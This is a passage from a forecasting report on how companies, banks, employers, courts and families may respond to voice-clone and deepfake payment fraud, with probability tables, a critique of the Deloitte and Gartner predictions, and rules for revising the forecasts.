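If fraud doubles every year, the price of a check roughly halves and total spending rises eightfold. If fraud stays flat, the extra checks cancel the savings from the lower price, so total spending stays the same. This exact balance depends on the assumed mix of payment sizes, and spending would fall if the companies made fewer small payments. Once a company checks every request, its spending stops growing, and further price drops reduce it.

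### From break-even values to probabilities

Suppose a company today would make a $100,000 payment because the requester's voice sounded right. A callback for a payment of that size becomes worthwhile in early 2029 on the high path, mid-2031 on the middle path and mid-2035 on the low path.

The company may not act straight away. When liability for card fraud moved to whoever kept the old method, the delays in replacing it implied roughly a 39% chance of replacement each year. A company that bears its own losses is in a similar position, so the same rate is a reasonable starting guess. Weighting the middle path at 50% and the other two at 25% each gives the company a 9% chance of adopting the callback by the end of 2029 and a 30% chance by the end of 2031.

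Those results depend heavily on the starting fraud rate. Using the earlier estimate for British companies, one successful fraud in about 29,000 requests, raises the two probabilities to 42% and 79%. Keeping the lower starting rate but assuming that fraud is certain to double every year gives only 37% for 2029. Measuring the starting rate would therefore improve the forecast more than further debate about growth.

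### Probabilities for the five settings

The model describes one company, but the five earlier questions concern shares of firms, numbers of banks and published rules. The probabilities below are judgments informed by the model and by past rates of adoption. Each is the chance that the answer is "yes" on 31 December of the given year. The midpoint of each range is the value used for scoring.

| Condition for "yes" | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
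|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of firms forbid paying $100,000 or more on a call alone | 10–25% | 35–60% | 55–75% |
| At most two of the ten largest US retail banks offer voice recognition | 10–20% | 25–45% | 45–65% |
| At least half of employers with fully remote jobs check new hires in person, or by document and liveness check, before giving access | 10–25% | 35–55% | 55–75% |
| At least five US jurisdictions require more than recognition of a voice or face once there is reason to suspect a fake | Under 1% | 2–6% | 10–25% |
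| At least half of US adults have agreed a code word with a close relative | Under 2% | 3–8% | 8–20% |

Nobody has measured what share of firms now have such a policy for business payments. If 75% do and the odds grow by 26% to 43% a year, as they did for callbacks to payees, the share will reach 90% between early 2030 and late 2031. A starting share of 85% would bring that forward to 2028, and one of 60% would delay it until at least the end of 2031. Firms are also reacting mainly to email fraud, so many of their policies may not mention calls. According to AFP, 70% of organisations that experienced payments fraud in 2025 named fraudulent email as a source, and 7% named a deepfake attempt. A survey of firms' policies on calls would change this forecast more than anything else.

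For bank call centres, suppose six of the ten banks offer voice recognition now, so four would have to withdraw it. Based on earlier replacements, each bank has at most a 36% chance of changing within three years without a new liability rule, and about a 77% chance with one. If the banks decided independently, these rates would give a 13% chance of at least four withdrawals by the end of 2029 without a rule, and an 86% chance with one. US banks fall between these cases because they already bear most of the loss when a criminal deceives the bank itself. They also watch each other, so a few withdrawals could lead to more. The forecast is closer to the lower figure because biometrics are still spreading. SAS's *Study*, carried out with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, surveyed 713 anti-fraud professionals and found that 45% said their organisations used physical biometrics against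 fraud, up from 34% in 2022. That category is wider than voice, so a yearly count of the banks' own pages would be better evidence.

Employers have a stronger incentive to check, because an impostor with a staff account can do far more damage than a check costs. Fortune (2026) reports that Experian, the credit-reporting company, expects firms to unwittingly hire fake candidates and give them access to internal systems, and expects skilled people to sell their help with technical interviews. If 30% of employers make an adequate check now, growth at the same rates would take the share to 50% between spring 2029 and late summer 2030. The 30% is a guess, and a survey of hiring managers could easily overturn it. The $362.9 million in "employment" losses that IC3 lists for 2025 can't replace that survey, because the category mainly covers job seekers cheated by fake employers.

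The court forecast is low because the federal rule can't take effect before December 2029, and at least four states would also have to act. By 2031, states would have had time to copy a federal text, if there is one. The forecast would rise if a state adopted the draft early.

Code words could reach half of adults by 2029 if a quarter already have one and adoption is as fast as it was for callbacks. But families don't have auditors and insurers to push them, as companies do. Many people will also decide that hanging up and calling back is enough. A national poll showing that 30% of adults had a code word would be a good reason to raise the forecast.

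### Deloitte's $40 billion

In May 2024 Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push annual US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. It scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud for exposure to generative AI, then assumed growth rates for them in conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. At the stated growth rate of 32% a year, $12.3 billion would grow to about $37 billion by 2027.

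The $40 billion that people usually quote as a forecast of AI fraud starts from a 2023 figure of $12.3 billion, which looks much more like losses from all online crime. The FBI's total for reported losses was $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024, so $12.3 billion would have been most or all of the 2023 total.

Read as a forecast of total losses, the $40 billion figure for 2027 has been fairly accurate so far. Its growth rate of 32% a year implies $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Reaching $40 billion would now take 38% growth in both 2026 and 2027, compared with the 26% that PPC Land reports for 2025. The experts' median forecasts for 2026 and 2028 imply about $30 billion in 2027 if AI progress is slow and $39 billion if it is rapid.

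If Deloitte's path is read as a forecast of AI-enabled fraud, its 2025 figure is about 24 times the $893 million in losses flagged as involving AI that year. Victims often don't know that a criminal used AI, but nobody has shown that 96% of the losses go unflagged for this reason.

The prediction can't be scored fairly until someone chooses between these two meanings. Even then, "could" and "as much as" allow for any lower figure. In the same article's aggressive scenario, email fraud using generative AI could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027. This narrower prediction is easier to test. All business email compromise, with or without AI, cost $2.7 billion in 2024, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), and about $3 billion in 2025. That total would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach $11.5 billion, so the prediction will probably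 prove far too high.

Deloitte has since published a more modest forecast. It expects US losses from authorised push payment fraud to grow 16% a year, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. In an aggressive scenario, they grow 22% a year, to $18.2 billion. The forecast draws on 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories, so a forecaster could check it in 2029 by adding up the same categories. But the FTC's data don't show directly which payments victims authorised, so the forecaster would also need Deloitte's assumptions about that.

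### Gartner's 30%

The second much-repeated forecast comes from Gartner (2024), a technology research and advisory company. In February 2024 it predicted that "by 2026" deepfake attacks on face biometrics would lead 30% of enterprises to stop considering face checks reliable on their own. Later retellings often apply this forecast to identity verification in general, but the original doesn't cover voiceprints or a clerk's recognition of a voice.

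At the end of 2026 nobody can say whether Gartner's prediction came true, because Gartner named no survey that would settle it, did not define "enterprise", and did not say whether "by 2026" meant the start or the end of the year. Even a clear "yes" would show only that firms had changed their opinion, since a firm might think a face check unreliable and still use it.

Gartner's later surveys measure attacks rather than trust in identity checks. Gartner (2025) found that 62% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations had experienced a deepfake attack in the past year. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* adds that 30% had seen one against face biometrics or identity verification, and 32% against voice biometrics. That 30% doesn't confirm the forecast, because an organisation can suffer an attack and still trust the check that stopped it.

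Exposure is hard to measure. Trusona (2026) reports that 74% of US security leaders had encountered or suspected a deepfake attack, based on a survey for Pindrop, which sells voice authentication and deepfake detection. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), only 6% of treasury staff reported a confirmed incident, while 40% were unsure. The questions and respondents differ, and many of those who were unsure would presumably count as "suspected" in the Pindrop survey.

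Gartner has since replaced its prediction with a newer one. According to *Deepfake Statistics 2026* by Ucar, who runs a company that sells security training, Gartner predicted in a May 2026 note that 40% of enterprises will consider face biometrics insufficient on their own by 2027. Raising the figure and moving the date by a year doesn't show whether the first forecast was right, and the new one will be just as hard to score unless somebody surveys enterprises on the question.

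### What crowds and experts have predicted

The closest Metaculus questions are about news events rather than identity checks. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether such an attempt would make a major front page. The crowd's final forecast was 75%, and one did. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) ended at 1%, and no politician in a G20 country blamed a loss on a deepfake before the deadline. For an older question, Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, the forecast was a 20% chance that such a video would pass two million views in 2018, and none did.

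These final forecasts look excellent, with an average squared error of 0.03. But Metaculus also publishes a score that covers the whole time a question was open. By its usual formula, the crowd's score on the election question was the same as a constant forecast of 65% would have earned. The equivalent constant forecasts for the other two questions are 62% and 23%, and the average squared error for all three rises to 0.21. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The crowd's forecasts were therefore only slightly informative while the outcomes were still in doubt, though three questions are too few to judge by. Two of the three also concern political deepfakes, the threat that Raza argues researchers overestimated.

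The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is more useful because it specifies a quantity, dates and a source, but it does not cover how often people check a caller's identity. In the SAS survey, 55% of respondents expected deepfake social engineering to increase significantly within 24 months. Nobody will be able to score that forecast without a definition of "significantly".

### Common errors

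The simplest mistake is to count one trend twice. Many of the institute's experts named deepfakes as a main driver of future losses, so their 22% growth forecast already includes the effect of deepfakes. Adding another 20% a year for better voice clones would raise growth to 46%, and after three years the assumed fraud rate would be 73% too high. A forecaster can also double-count by treating several published numbers as independent support. Trusona, which sells caller verification, lists the FBI, Deloitte, Gartner and Pindrop figures together, and calls the FBI's $893 million the "national floor" and Deloitte's projection "the trend line". Those two figures appear to measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

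Vendors' growth rates cause even larger errors. Pindrop predicted that deepfake fraud could rise by 162% in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* (2026) reports that Pindrop then measured a 1,210% rise in AI-enabled fraud. The two figures may differ partly because they measure different things. KnowBe4's *AI-Driven Fraud Surged by 1200% in December 2025* (2026) quotes Pindrop's definition as "AI fraud (or non-live fraud)", which could include bots that don't imitate anyone. Starting from one fraudulent request in 100,000, growth of 1,210% a year would make 29% of requests fraudulent after four years and give an impossible result of nearly four frauds per request after five.

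Ucar and Trusona both repeat Pindrop's figure for 2024 as a rise of more than 1,300%, from about one attempt a month to seven a day. But seven a day is about 210 a month, which would be a rise of roughly 21,000%, so at least one of those numbers must refer to something else.

People also introduce errors when they copy figures. AFP's article puts annual losses from business email compromise at roughly $30 billion, ten times the FBI's total. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) gives the Arup loss as $3.2 million, apparently after treating US$25 million as Hong Kong dollars. A forecaster who used either figure without checking its source would start with an error of roughly a factor of ten.

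Assuming that staff always follow a policy makes the check look more effective than it is. In the earlier example, skipped callbacks cut the share of frauds stopped from 90% to 54%, which would raise the break-even value at the end of 2029 on the high path from $43,000 to $71,000. Some new policies also rely on the wrong evidence. In AFP's article, a former treasurer describes how someone used a deepfake to request a wire payment over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The response included making new suppliers confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The recording is useful to have, but someone using a live face swap could pass the check. A survey might well still count the firm as having tightened its checks.

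A criminal who can get paid by sending an email has little reason to clone a voice, yet forecasters often assume that criminals will use the most advanced method available. *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026), from Nacha, which runs the rules for US bank-to-bank payments, shows that the share of organisations reporting attempted email compromise rose from 63% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. The newsletter This Week in Fintech reports that most fraudulent selfies are still low-effort fakes. If callbacks become universal, criminals may abandon phone calls, so the fraud rate could fall again after the checks spread.

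### The case for faster change

The best argument for an early end to default trust is that a check could suddenly become much cheaper. If a 10-cent app prompt replaced the $6 callback and stopped the same share of frauds, the break-even value would fall from $667,000 to about $11,000 with no increase in fraud. With the $6 callback, the fraud rate would have to double almost six times to lower the break-even value that far. Banks already have apps on their customers' phones, and large companies already have sign-in systems for staff, so some could make this change within months.

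Attacks may also become more frequent and harder to reverse. A forecast in Fortune (2025) says that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" and that some major retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. The listening tests described earlier don't fully support the first claim, but automated calls on that scale would matter even with imperfect voices. Jagtiani and colleagues write that some frauds impersonating executives trigger a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, whereas older wire frauds took two or three days. Victims recover less money when they have less time to notice the fraud. Jagtiani and colleagues also point out that the share of organisations recovering at least three quarters of their losses fell from 41% in 2023 to 22% in 2024. It rose to 30% in 2025, so the decline may not continue.

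A public body could also force faster change, as Mexico's banking regulator did with its 90-day deadline. Gartner (2026) predicts that 40% of government organisations will have a dedicated "TrustOps" function by 2028 to counter impersonation and disinformation. One of its analysts warns of a retreat to "paper-and-in-person interactions". Creating a TrustOps function doesn't in itself add an identity check, but governments that stopped accepting remote identity checks for benefits or tax would probably influence private firms too.

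### The case for slower change

However, most fraud still doesn't need a familiar voice, and other defences have kept some of it down. British losses to chief-executive fraud fell by half in 2025 while cloning improved. Jagtiani and colleagues also cite a 20% fall in the number of British authorised push payment frauds in 2024, which they link to systems that interrupt suspicious payments. If banks can stop the transfer, companies and customers may never need to change how they treat a call. But the number of these frauds rose again in 2025.

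Institutions also keep weak checks for a long time when somebody else bears the loss. Security questions and texted codes are still in use more than nine years after NIST acted against them. In the SAS survey, 84% of respondents called budget restrictions a major or moderate obstacle to adopting anti-fraud technology. A bank can also respond to cloning by adding a detector that customers don't see, while still accepting their voices as proof of identity.

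Change will probably come faster in business payments and hiring, where the organisation that pays for the check also avoids the loss, than in courts and families. Bank call centres could change at either pace, and a single appeals court ruling might determine which.

### When to review the forecast

Deciding on the rules now makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence later. The revised probabilities in the table are for the end of 2029 and, like the originals, are the author's judgment.

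| When | Evidence | Raise the forecast if | Lower the forecast if |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027, or when a survey first asks | Share of firms forbidding payment on a call alone | 85% or more: to 70–85% | Under 70%: to 10–25% |
| June 2027 | Federal committees' decision on the deepfake rule | They publish it and a state adopts the text: to 5–10% | They don't publish it: to 1–2% |
| 31 December 2027 | The ten banks' public pages | Two or more banks withdraw voice recognition in a year: to 45–65% | None withdraws it: to 15–30% |
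| Early 2028 | Survey of hiring managers | 40% or more make an adequate check: to 60–80% | Under 20% do: to 5–15% |
| Early 2028 | National poll on code words | 30% or more have one: to 10–20% | Under 10% do: to under 2% |

Forecasters need a more general rule for unplanned events. They can convert the probability to odds, then multiply the odds by the ratio of the event's probability if the final answer is "yes" to its probability if the answer is "no". Suppose the forecast is 35% that most banks will drop voice recognition in their call centres by 2029, and an appeals court then rules that a voice alone is not a commercially reasonable security procedure. If that ruling is four times as likely when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no", the odds rise from 0.54 to 2.15 and the probability from 35% to 68%.

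The absence of such a ruling is also evidence, but much weaker. If the chance of a ruling by the end of 2027 was 12% in the first kind of world and 3% in the second, a year without one lowers the forecast from 35% to about 33%.
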